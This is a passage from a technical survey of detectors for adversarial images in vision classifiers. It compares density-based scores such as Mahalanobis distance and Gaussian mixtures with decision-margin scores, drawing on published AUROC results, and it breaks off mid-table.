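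A threshold set using only clean inputs controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed attacks. *VoteAlign* (2026) observes that at low false positive rates, the detector can miss attacks whose scores overlap with the upper tail of clean scores. In the worked example, the detector catches 88% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 80% at 1%, and 68% at 0.1%.

Some detectors fit a Gaussian to the clean scores and set the threshold three standard deviations from the mean. *DetectViT* (2026) does this to find backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. For one of its four attacks, 77.7% of clean scores lay within one standard deviation of the mean, against 68.3% for a true Gaussian. The share within three standard deviations was close to the theoretical value, and only that part of the fit affects the threshold. Using the 99th percentile instead, which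 assumes no particular distribution, gave comparable detection for all four attacks, so the separation between the two sets of scores mattered more than the method of setting the threshold.

One can also fit two components to unlabelled scores and set the threshold where they cross. *Regression Augmentation With Data-Driven Segmentation* (2025) does this with squared Mahalanobis distances to separate rare from common samples in ordinary datasets. The method is risky for adversarial detection because EM will return two components even if the data contain no attacks, in which case the second component may describe only the tail of the clean scores.

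No choice of threshold helps much if the two densities nearly coincide. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, 2020) trained a digit classifier to gather each class around a fixed centre, then attacked it with a version of PGD that moved features towards the centre of a wrong class. In a two-dimensional projection, the altered digits formed their own clusters, which overlapped the clean clusters of the target class. They saw similar overlap in an ordinary classifier and in networks protected by three existing detectors. They therefore added a separate component for adversarial features to the mixture and trained the network to keep it away from the clean components.

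## The case that adversarial inputs fall in low-density regions

Density detectors depend on adversarial features looking unusual, so the overlap that Joe and colleagues saw is a problem for them. Zheng and Hong claim that when a classifier wrongly assigns an adversarial input to a class, the classifier's hidden states are "quite different" from those for natural members of that class. If so, a mixture fitted to clean features will give the adversarial input a low density. In tests where attackers did not know about the detector, the evidence for this was much stronger for some attacks and layers than for others.

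### Why altered inputs might look unusual

Zheng and Hong start from an older idea that adversarial inputs occupy pockets of low probability, which training data rarely or never reach. There may be infinitely many such pockets, so a defender cannot fill them all with training examples. Modelling the distribution of whole images is very hard, but features usually have fewer dimensions and simpler distributions, so Zheng and Hong look for the pockets there.

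A small change to an input can also cause a large change in a feature. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who shifts every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes that sum by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each weight has magnitude 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the sum changes by 1.54. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.03.

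This explains why features move far, but not where they end up. The attacker only needs the classifier to give a wrong answer, so the features could still land among real members of the wrong class.

Whether a detector flags an adversarial input also depends on which density it checks. Suppose the earlier mixture, with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, models the features at a layer some way before the output. An adversarial input has a feature value of 0.5 at that layer, but the classifier assigns it to class 1. Its log density under class 1 is −7.0, lower than that of 99.95% of the class's members. Its log density under the whole mixture is −1.7, close to the maximum, because the value is typical of class 0. A detector that checks the density under the predicted class flags this input, while one that checks the whole mixture or the nearest class accepts it.

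### One mixture per class

Zheng and Hong's detector, I-defender, uses the per-class mixtures and thresholds introduced earlier, fitted to the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers. The convolutional layers are harder to model because their activations depend on position in the image. When the classifier assigns a new input to class $c$, I-defender rejects the input if its likelihood under the mixture for $c$ is below that class's threshold.

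In the first test, the attackers knew nothing about the defence and made their FGSM inputs on a substitute network with a different architecture. Zheng and Hong compared I-defender with Defense-GAN, which trains a generative network on clean images and flags any input the network cannot reproduce closely. The table gives AUROC on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| FGSM step $\epsilon$ | MNIST, I-defender | MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, I-defender | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN |
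|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.775 |
| 0.2 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.940 |
| 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

I-defender's advantage over Defense-GAN is largest when the changes are smallest. This fits the amplification argument, since Defense-GAN tries to detect the change in the image itself. But the top scores come from an easy test, because FGSM is a crude attack and a step of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white.

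The second test used CIFAR-10 and attackers who knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector. The comparison was with two supervised detectors, SafetyNet and a subnetwork attached to the classifier. Their developers had trained both on just one iterative $L_\infty$ attack, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 13%. The SafetyNet column shows the variant that did better on most attacks.

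| Attack (classifier's accuracy under it) | I-defender, 95% threshold | I-defender, 99% threshold | SafetyNet | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative $L_\infty$ (13%), used in training | 81.3 | 79.0 | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| Iterative $L_2$ (11%) | 79.4 | 74.2 | 93.9 | 98.7 |
| FGSM (28%) | 87.5 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| DeepFool (25%) | 87.6 | 90.7 | 86.6 | 49.3 |
| Iterative $L_\infty$ (30%) | 78.7 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 49.3 |
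| FGSM (46%) | 85.0 | 87.6 | 60.9 | 49.3 |

The supervised detectors did best on the attack they were trained on and on the closely related $L_2$ attack. They were unreliable on the other attacks, and the subnetwork did no better than guessing on a weaker version of its training attack. I-defender scored between 74 and 91 on every attack. Its lowest scores came from the iterative attacks, which can push a feature further into the wrong class.

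The paper calls these figures detection AUC, but AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so it could not differ between the 95% and 99% settings. The figures probably measure performance at a fixed threshold, so they are not directly comparable with the MNIST scores. They also exclude attackers who know the detector, against whom I-defender did considerably worse.

### Comparing the mixture's answer with the classifier's

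Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argue that low density under the predicted class is only half the evidence. A slightly altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Its features should therefore be "too atypical" of the class the network chose and "too typical" of some other class, presumably the original one. Their detector, ADA (anomaly detection of attacks), looks for both signs:

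1. Fit a density to each class's features at a chosen layer.
2. For a new input with predicted class $c^*$, find the other class $\hat{c}$ with the highest density. This is the best guess at the original class.
3. Divide the two densities by their sum to get a pair of probabilities, $P$. Do the same with the network's softmax probabilities for the two classes to get $Q$.
4. Flag the input if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pairs exceeds a threshold:

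$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c \in \{c^*, \hat{c}\}} P_c \log \frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the pairs agree and grows as they differ more. If the network gives the predicted class 0.9 and the other class 0.1, while the densities imply 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. For an ordinary input with $P = (0.98, 0.02)$ and $Q = (0.95, 0.05)$, it is 0.01.

Like the log-odds, $P$ does not depend on the overall level of the densities. ADA therefore tests whether the mixture and the classifier give similar class probabilities, and it can accept an input that is far from every class if they do. With ideal tied-covariance features, a mixture could reproduce the softmax layer exactly, and every input would then have a divergence of zero. ADA relies only on a relative version of the low-density claim, in which the mixture gives the predicted class a lower probability than the network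 does.

Miller and colleagues add several refinements. ReLU features are never negative, yet a Gaussian gives some probability to negative values, so they fit the mixture to the logarithms of the features instead. They also compute the statistic at several layers and keep the largest value. Finally, they average over all possible original classes and adjust for the classifier's ordinary mistakes:

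$$\sum_{c \neq c^*} P(\text{original} = c)\; \frac{D_{KL}(P^{(c)} \,\|\, Q^{(c)})}{P(\text{answer} = c^* \mid \text{true class} = c)}$$

The denominator is large for pairs of classes that the network often confuses on clean images, so a disagreement between cat and dog counts for less than one between cat and truck.

The next table gives AUROC for FGSM. The first two detectors use a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on every training feature. The first checks only the predicted class, and the second applies ADA's comparison. The last uses several layers and the weighting above.

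| Test | Predicted class only | ADA, one layer | ADA, several layers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| MNIST, noise in training and test images | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| MNIST, noise in some test images only | 0.783 | 0.920 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.924 |

Comparing against a second class helped most when harmless noise appeared only at test time. Noise makes a feature unusual for its class without making it typical of another, so a detector that checks only the predicted class raises false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the second class made almost no difference by itself, and nearly all the gain came from using more layers and weighting the classes.

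Averages over a whole layer can hide changes in a few neurons. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters only a small share of the pixels but changes those drastically. To catch it, Miller and colleagues built a local version of ADA that models every pair of features separately, or 79,800 pairs for a layer of 400. This raised AUROC on MNIST from 0.940 to 0.989. Counting the separate white regions in each image, without a mixture model, reached 0.97, because a clean digit usually forms one region and JSMA leaves stray white dots. A high score against such a visible attack is therefore weak evidence that adversarial inputs fall in low-density regions.

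The Carlini-Wagner attack is a harder test. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 80% of CIFAR-10 images altered with it had a higher likelihood under a kernel density model than the originals did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial inputs fell in low-density regions. The local version of ADA still reached an AUROC of 0.911 against this attack, catching 81% of the altered images at a false positive rate of 12%. The best earlier detector for which they had both figures had a false positive rate of 28% when it caught as many.

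The detector wrongly flagged 12% of clean images overall, but 19% of those that the classifier got wrong. Misclassified images look more like attacks because their features already don't match the predicted class.

### The Mahalanobis detector and its tuning

Lee and colleagues kept the density simple and relied on combining layers. For a layer $\ell$ with feature $f_\ell(x)$, their score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

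$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c}\right)^{\top} \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c}\right)$$

The full procedure has four steps:

1. At the end of each block of layers, average each feature map over its positions. Then compute the class means and one tied covariance from the clean training images.
2. For a new image, find the nearest class mean at each layer and change every pixel by a small $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. This is meant to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs.
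3. Compute $M_\ell$ for the adjusted image at each layer.
4. Add the scores with weights, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, and compare the total with a threshold.

Lee and colleagues fit the Gaussians to clean data alone, but they use adversarial examples to choose $\epsilon$ and to learn the weights $\alpha_\ell$ with a logistic regression that separates clean images from attacked ones. They set aside 10% of the test images for this tuning. The method is therefore partly supervised. The regression fits whatever combination of scores separates its training examples, so low density need not count as evidence of an attack at every layer.

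They tested two situations. In one, the detector trained on the same attack that it later faced. In the other, it trained only on FGSM. The baseline was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses distances to a feature's nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the nearby data fill. AUROC in percent for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 was:

| Attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, FGSM only | LID, same attack | LID, FGSM only |
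|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.3 | 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 88.5 | 71.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |

The weights learned from FGSM carried over well to the Carlini-Wagner attack and to the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. They carried over less reliably to DeepFool. The DeepFool score fell from 95.7 to 72.2 on a ResNet trained to read house numbers, but did not fall on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet. A defender who tunes the detector on one attack therefore cannot tell in advance how well it will handle another.

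### Which layers hold the evidence

In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) compared ADA and the Mahalanobis distance under the same conditions. The attackers again knew the classifier but not the detector, and the Mahalanobis baseline used the penultimate layer without a regression trained on attacks. Their own detector used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator also checked whether the image belonged to the class the classifier had assigned.

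They measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average share of attacks caught over this range. Random guessing would catch 10%. The Carlini-Wagner columns cover attacks that continued until the network gave the wrong class more than 90% probability.

| Detector | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner |
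|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 95% | 27% | 82% | 27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93% | 52% | 89% | 46% |
| ADA | 86% | 80% | 89% | 66% |
| GAN discriminator | 96% | 94% | 91% | 77% |

On MNIST, the simplest density method was almost as good as the best detector, and ADA was the weakest of the four. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ranking of the density methods reversed. The Mahalanobis distance matched ADA against FGSM but detected far fewer Carlini-Wagner images. Two of ADA's three designers worked on this study, though its results favoured their newer method over ADA. Much of Lee and colleagues' success against the Carlini-Wagner attack probably came from the earlier layers and the tuning, since the distance at the penultimate layer was not enough in this study.

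Wang and colleagues studied where in a network the evidence of an adversarial change disappears. They altered pictures of cats until a ResNet classified them as dogs, then plotted the features from several layers in two dimensions. After the first convolutional layer, the altered cats still lay among the clean cats. By the eleventh, they lay between cats and dogs. At the penultimate layer, some were very close to clean dogs.

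This ordering is expected, because the penultimate feature must cross the classifier's boundary for the answer to change, whereas the first layers respond mostly to the picture itself. But it is a problem for mixtures. Features near the output are the easiest to fit but the least abnormal, while those near the input are the most revealing but too high-dimensional and irregular for a mixture to describe well. ADA's results are consistent with this ordering. On CIFAR-10, the penultimate layer gave the largest statistic in only 23% of detections, and the two earlier layers accounted for the rest.

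Low density has to mean low density under the predicted class. At the first layer, cat images altered to be classified as dogs still resemble ordinary cats, so their density is normal under the whole mixture and low only under "dog". A nearest-class score, which Lee and colleagues use, would miss this mismatch.

### Whether a better density detects more

If low density is the signal, a more accurate density should detect more attacks. Ahuja and colleagues tested this with the same three densities whose classification accuracy they had compared. They first averaged neighbouring values and used principal component analysis to keep the directions that held 99.5% of the variance, which kept the covariance estimates manageable. AUROC in percent against FGSM was:

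| Network and layer | Mixture | Separate covariances | Tied covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, outermost | 87.2 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| MNIST, innermost | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, outermost | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, innermost | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, outermost | 85.7 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, innermost | 88.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 |

Dropping the tied covariance improved detection in every row, and by almost 30 points at the inner MNIST layer. But at that layer, the tied Gaussian classified clean digits much more accurately than the mixture did. So a density can separate classes well but detect attacks poorly, or the reverse.

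Replacing one Gaussian per class with a mixture helped much less. The two methods gave identical results on every test at the innermost DenseNet layer, as they would if the Bayesian information criterion had selected a single component. Averaged over OOD and adversarial tests, separate Gaussians improved on tied ones by 6.0 and 9.0 points at the two inner layers, while mixtures improved on tied ones by 5.5 and 8.1 points.

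The mixture did clearly worse in some tests. When a CIFAR-10 ResNet had to reject scenes from another photo collection, LSUN, the mixture scored 75.3 at the middle layer, compared with 84.3 for the tied Gaussian and 82.9 for separate Gaussians. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the mixture's extra parameters.

They also tested a video attack called adversarial framing, which adds a border four pixels wide to each frame and leaves the picture intact. With full access to the classifier, the attack cut the accuracy of a network that recognises human activities from 84.1% to 4.2%. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 12.0 because the network assigned higher confidence to the framed videos than to the clean ones. At the logit layer, separate Gaussians reached an AUROC of 99.4, the mixture 97.6 and the tied Gaussian 83.2. The attack may have been easy to detect because the border is a consistent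 and conspicuous change, but the test shows that a network's features can be used to detect an attack even when softmax confidence fails.

### Summing over classes or taking the nearest

Even with the right Gaussians, there is a choice about how to combine them. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that Lee and colleagues' nearest-class score does not follow the density. Let $d_j(h)$ be the Mahalanobis distance from a feature $h$ to the mean of class $j$. With $k$ equally common classes and a tied covariance, the density is a constant times $\sum_j e^{-d_j(h)^2/2}$. Taking the logarithm and dropping the constant gives their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement):

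$$\mathrm{GEM}(h) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j(h)^2/2}$$

Taking the nearest class keeps only the largest term of the sum, which can change which of two features looks more unusual. In the mixture with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, the nearest-class score, halved to match the formula, is −2.0 for the feature 2 and −1.8 for the feature −1.9, so 2 looks more unusual. But 2 lies between the classes and receives density from both. Its GEM score is −1.3, while the score for −1.9 remains −1.8, so −1.9 is the rarer feature.

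The difference is at most $\log k$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred, and it reaches that limit only for a feature equally far from every class mean. Distances in feature space usually vary much more. For a 128-dimensional Gaussian, half the squared distance to the mean averages 64 and has a standard deviation of 8. Consistent with this, the two scores performed almost identically on six sets of OOD images. AUROC was 93.23 for GEM and 93.24 for the nearest class on CIFAR-10, and 82.67 and 82.70 on CIFAR-100.

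Morteza and Li did not test adversarial inputs in these experiments. They define an ideal detector as one that thresholds the clean density, which is the best possible test if abnormal features are spread evenly over the space. This definition fits attacks less well, because an attack may concentrate its features near a particular class. A better test would then compare the clean density with the density of the attack's features.

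### Gaussian detectors in recent comparisons

The Mahalanobis detector is still a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against thirteen kinds of altered image, and its results depended heavily on the attack. The paper's own detector compares an image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after the pixel values have been rounded to prime numbers according to a secret key. The table gives accuracy at telling clean from altered images for some of the attacks.

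| Attack | Mahalanobis detector | Kaul and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| Square attack (uses only the model's outputs) | 89.2% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial patch | 86.4% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 73.8% | 98.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| AutoAttack (a set of strong attacks) | 68.9% | 97.9% |
| Rotation | 50.3% | 95.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 49.8% | 85.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector did no better than chance against blur and rotation. Its accuracy against FGSM was 73.8%, whereas Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.9%. These measures differ, since accuracy depends on the threshold, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the tuning differed too.

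The results also depended on the type of network. Kaul and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The baseline's score for PGD fell from 0.91 on the ResNet-18 to 0.65 on a vision transformer, and its scores on the transformer were between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks in that comparison. A detector that flags every input scores 0.67 if half of them are adversarial, so the transformer scores are not evidence that the baseline could tell adversarial inputs from clean ones.

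The Mahalanobis detector does better in other comparisons. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) describes its new method as matching or exceeding LID and the Mahalanobis detector in simpler settings such as FGSM on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the older methods remain competitive there. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of the heavily altered CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false positive rate, while softmax confidence and a score based on the overall level of the logits flagged none. However, an attacker who included the distance in the attack's objective could cut its detection rate to zero.

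Researchers have also applied the low-density argument to vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and captions in one feature space. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that clean features concentrate along a few directions more strongly in these models than in an ordinary image classifier. They argue that attacks push features out of these directions, which increases their average distance to clean features. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to this shift because it gives more weight to directions in which clean features vary little.

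In a simple version of the argument, an attack adds a change $\delta$ that is unrelated to where the clean features lie, so the expected squared distance to a random clean feature rises by exactly $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The argument is limited because an attack can avoid that rise by moving the feature towards other clean data.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistently high detection scores using the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, kernel density and LID. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, found that a detector based on an image's similarity to many general text prompts outperformed scores of this kind. Their detector is a small network trained on examples of attacks, so it uses information that a density fitted only to clean images lacks. It still draws on the Gaussian idea, since one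 of its inputs is a squared Mahalanobis distance computed on the prompt similarities.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) shows that a detector can succeed in a small test and fail in a larger one. In a pilot with 100 images per category, a regression on Mahalanobis distances from several layers separated adversarial images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. On the full test set of 24,404 images, it detected no adversarial images. The mean distance was 6.75 times as large as in the pilot, so the boundary learned on the pilot no longer separated adversarial images from clean ones. The researchers tried five repairs, including refitting the Gaussian and rescaling each dimension, but none caught more than 4.4% of their own adversarial images.

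## The case that closeness to the boundary is the signal

A margin detector flags inputs that lie close to a class boundary, even if they look ordinary. If a tiny change would reverse a decision, we should trust it less, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input. Attackers also try to keep their changes small, and the smallest change that succeeds leaves the input just past a boundary.

In *MANDA* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues used this point about attackers to design a detector for network intrusion systems. An attacker in that setting slightly alters malicious traffic, for example by changing the time between packets, so that a classifier labels it benign. One of the detector's two tests adds a little random noise to an input and checks whether the label changes, which is more likely near a boundary.

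The evidence that closeness to the boundary signals an adversarial input is strong for attacks that minimise the size of the change and much weaker for attacks that aim for high confidence.

### Measuring the margin

A fitted mixture gives an estimated margin, $|g|/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$, but this is the distance to the mixture's boundary, which may not be the classifier's. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, avoid the problem by using the final layer's own weights. For a feature $h$ with predicted class $i$ and a rival class $c$, they compute

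$$\tilde{D}(h, c) = \frac{|(w_i - w_c)^{\top}h + (b_i - b_c)|}{\lVert w_i - w_c \rVert}$$

The numerator is the difference between two logits the classifier has already produced. The denominators depend only on the weights, so a defender can compute them in advance.

The formula gives the distance to the plane where classes $i$ and $c$ tie. This is a lower bound on the distance to class $c$'s region, because a third class may have a higher logit than both at the nearest point on that plane. Suppose a feature is a single number $x$ and the logits of three classes are $0$, $x - 1$ and $2x - 4$. At $x = 0$ the first class has the highest logit. The third class ties with it at $x = 2$, so the formula gives 2, but the second class has a higher logit there, and the third does not have the highest until $x$ passes 3. The formula is always exact for the nearest rival, which is the second class here.

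Liu and Qin checked the formula's bound by running a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on the features. The attack can only overestimate the true distance, and the formula can only underestimate it. The two estimates differed by less than 1.5%, so the formula's error must be smaller than that. The attack took 992.2 milliseconds per image and class. The classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image, with or without the formula.

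Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, instead solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest feature vector at which two classes tie and no other class scores higher. Every coordinate must also be at least zero, because ReLU features are never negative. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the true minimum.

Both methods work in feature space and leave open how much the image itself would have to change. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, measure that directly. Their robust radius is the smallest $L_\infty$ change to the input that alters the label. Computing it exactly is intractable for modern networks, so they search for it:

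- RR-BS takes the FGSM direction and doubles the step until the label changes. It then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change.
- RR-Fast moves the image a short way in the same direction, measures how quickly each rival class catches up, and extrapolates. If the lead over a rival falls from 6.0 to 5.8 when the image moves by 0.01, the lead should vanish at 0.3.

The table compares these searches with two established ones, DeepFool and FAB, on a CIFAR-10 network. Here AUROC is the chance that a misclassified image looks more suspicious than a correctly classified one.

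| Score | Images per second | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 952.4 | 0.9373 |
| RR-Fast | 824.7 | 0.9574 |
| RR-BS with FGSM | 59.6 | 0.9585 |
| FAB | 17.7 | 0.9634 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 9.0 | 0.9649 |
| DeepFool | 6.0 | 0.9583 |

The most expensive searches improved on the cheapest by less than 0.01, so a rough radius is enough for this purpose.

### How margin relates to softmax confidence

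With two classes, the final layer's margin is $|g|/\lVert w\rVert$ and the softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$, where $g$ is the difference between the logits and $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Both increase with $|g|$ and depend on nothing else about the input, so they rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. An attack that produces high confidence therefore also produces a wide margin.

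With more than two classes, the margin and the score can disagree. The margin divides the gap between two logits by a denominator that depends on the pair of classes, and the score can average over several other classes. Neural collapse removes the first difference by giving the weight vectors equal lengths and equal angles between them. All the denominators are then the same, so the margin is the gap between the two largest logits divided by a constant.

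A margin in input space contains more information. To a first approximation it is $|g|/\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert$, so it also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the pixels. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, use a related quantity, the length of the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input, with the predicted class as the label. They call it input sensitivity. For two classes it equals

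$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert}{1 + e^{|g|}}$$

At the boundary, this sensitivity is half the length of $\nabla_x g$. When the predicted class leads by 10, it is about 0.00005 times that length. High sensitivity is therefore a sign of a small margin, and computing the sensitivity takes only one backward pass through the network.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Liu and Qin built their detector for OOD inputs, on the assumption that a classifier decides less firmly about images unlike its training data. They average the distance over all rival classes and divide by the feature's distance from $\mu_G$, the mean of the training features. With $C$ classes, the score is

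$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq i} \frac{\tilde{D}(h, c)}{\lVert h - \mu_G \rVert}$$

They divide the distances to the boundaries because these distances tend to grow as features move away from the mean. To explain this growth, they model the features as a mixture of equally common spherical Gaussians whose means have the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. All the class boundaries then pass through the overall mean, so moving a feature twice as far from the mean in the same direction doubles its distance to every boundary.

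Suppose two classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the boundary is the vertical axis. A clean feature at (1, 0.2) has a margin of 1, and an OOD feature at (2, 4) has a margin of 2. By margin alone, the OOD feature looks more trustworthy. Dividing each margin by the feature's distance from the overall mean gives 0.98 for the clean feature and 0.45 for the OOD one.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, dividing by distance from the mean raised AUROC from 90.5 to 93.7 for photographs of plants and animals, from 86.8 to 92.1 for textures, and by a little over one point for two sets of scenes. Distance from the mean was near chance by itself, with AUROC between 42 and 59. Liu and Qin's detector also improved as they averaged over more rival classes, and it was weakest when they used only the nearest boundary, which is the margin in the strict sense.

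The next table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over four sets of OOD images.

| Network | Liu and Qin's score | Mahalanobis detector | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.3 | 55.2 | 82.0 |

Some individual CIFAR-10 results favour the Mahalanobis detector, although the averages do not. It had the higher AUROC on the iSUN scenes (97.9 against 95.9), and with thresholds set to accept 95% of clean images, it accepted 16.8% of house-number images against 22.6%. On ImageNet, its AUROC was close to chance on one of the four sets (52.7) and below chance on two others (42.4 and 41.8).

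Liu and Qin tested OOD inputs but no attacks, so nobody had altered the images to put them on a particular side of a boundary or far past it. The division can also miss unusual inputs. In the earlier mixture with means of 0 and 4, a feature of 20 is 18 units from both the boundary and the overall mean, while a feature of 4 is 2 units from each. Both get a ratio of 1, although a feature of 20 is very unusual under this mixture.

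### Adversarial features that stop at the boundary

Yousefzadeh measured the margins of adversarial images in the 64-feature penultimate layer of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 ResNet. One test image was 2.494 from the nearest boundary in feature space, while its adversarial version was 0.0001 away. The adversarial version of every test image was closer to a boundary than any clean training or test image, so a simple threshold on that distance detected all the adversarial images.

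Yousefzadeh argues that the same rule would not work on pixels, because clean images also lie very close to boundaries there. In feature space most clean images are relatively far from a boundary.

The study also measured each feature's distance to the convex hull of the training features (the smallest convex region that contains them all), which is a rough measure of how unusual the feature is. The clean version of the example image was 0.845 from the hull and the adversarial version was 0.640. Standard attacks such as DeepFool generally moved features towards the hull. By this measure the altered images looked more ordinary than the originals, so a detector that flags unusual features could have missed them while a margin detector caught them.

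But a margin of 0.0001 means the attack stopped almost as soon as the label changed. A slightly longer step would make the adversarial feature much harder to separate from clean ones. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that attacks far from the boundaries may be possible.

Some clean images are also ambiguous to the network and have small margins. Test image 732, which shows a bird with parallel wires above and below it, had a feature 0.3745 from the nearest boundary and 2.143 from the hull. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the margin rose to 1.225 and the distance to the hull fell to 0.605.

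Images like this limit how loosely a defender can set the threshold. Every adversarial image was closer to a boundary than to the hull, but so were 21.7% of clean test images, all of which a detector using this comparison would flag. The stricter threshold avoided these false alarms only because the adversarial margins were so small.

### Margin as a check on ordinary mistakes

Much of the work on margin is meant to help decide which predictions a person should review. For that purpose, flagging an ambiguous image of a bird is useful even though no attack took place.

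Yan and Weng found that misclassified images lie closer to boundaries than correctly classified ones. On a ResNet-18, the median robust radius was 0.00089 for correct answers and 0.00017 for wrong ones. Distances in pixel space are tiny, as Yousefzadeh noted, but they still carry information about errors.

They also introduced radius-aware training (RAT), which pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with ordinary training, AUROC was 0.898 for softmax confidence and 0.926 for the radius. RAT raised these to 0.937 and 0.959, so the new training accounts for more of the total gain than the new score does.

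Ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, had mixed effects. On the ResNet-18, it widened the median radius to 0.00334 for correct answers and 0.00049 for wrong ones, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.829 to 0.825. On the WideResNet, it raised AUROC to 0.955, almost the level reached with RAT.

The radius did worse on ImageNet. With RAT its AUROC was 0.847, while softmax confidence had 0.868 on the same network and 0.864 on an ordinary one. A defender with a large classifier could therefore do the extra computation and get a less useful score.

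In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) argue that margin alone gives a false sense of robustness. They estimated each CIFAR-10 image's margin from the length of the perturbation an attack added, and counted the steps the attack needed. The attack needed very different numbers of steps for images with similar margins.

How much this counts against margin depends on what limits the attacker. If the limit is the size of the change, two inputs with truly equal margins are equally vulnerable by definition. The number of steps matters to an attacker with little computing time. The margins were also only estimates, since an attack may take a longer route to the boundary than necessary.

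Nayak and colleagues combined margin with a measure of how much the classifier relies on fine detail. They removed the highest-frequency bands of an image one at a time until the prediction changed. A prediction that changes early depends on fine detail, which many attacks alter. They scaled both measures from 0 (vulnerable) to 1 (robust) and used their harmonic mean as a trust score. An image with 0.9 on one measure and 0.1 on the other scores 0.18, so a high value on one cannot make up for a low value on the other. A clustering algorithm then split the images into a trusted group and a group for people to check.

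The next table gives the percentage of images in the second group that the classifier got wrong. The two figures in each cell come from margins estimated with PGD and with DeepFool. The fine-detail measure does not use an attack, so it has one figure.

| Network | Margin alone | Fine detail alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
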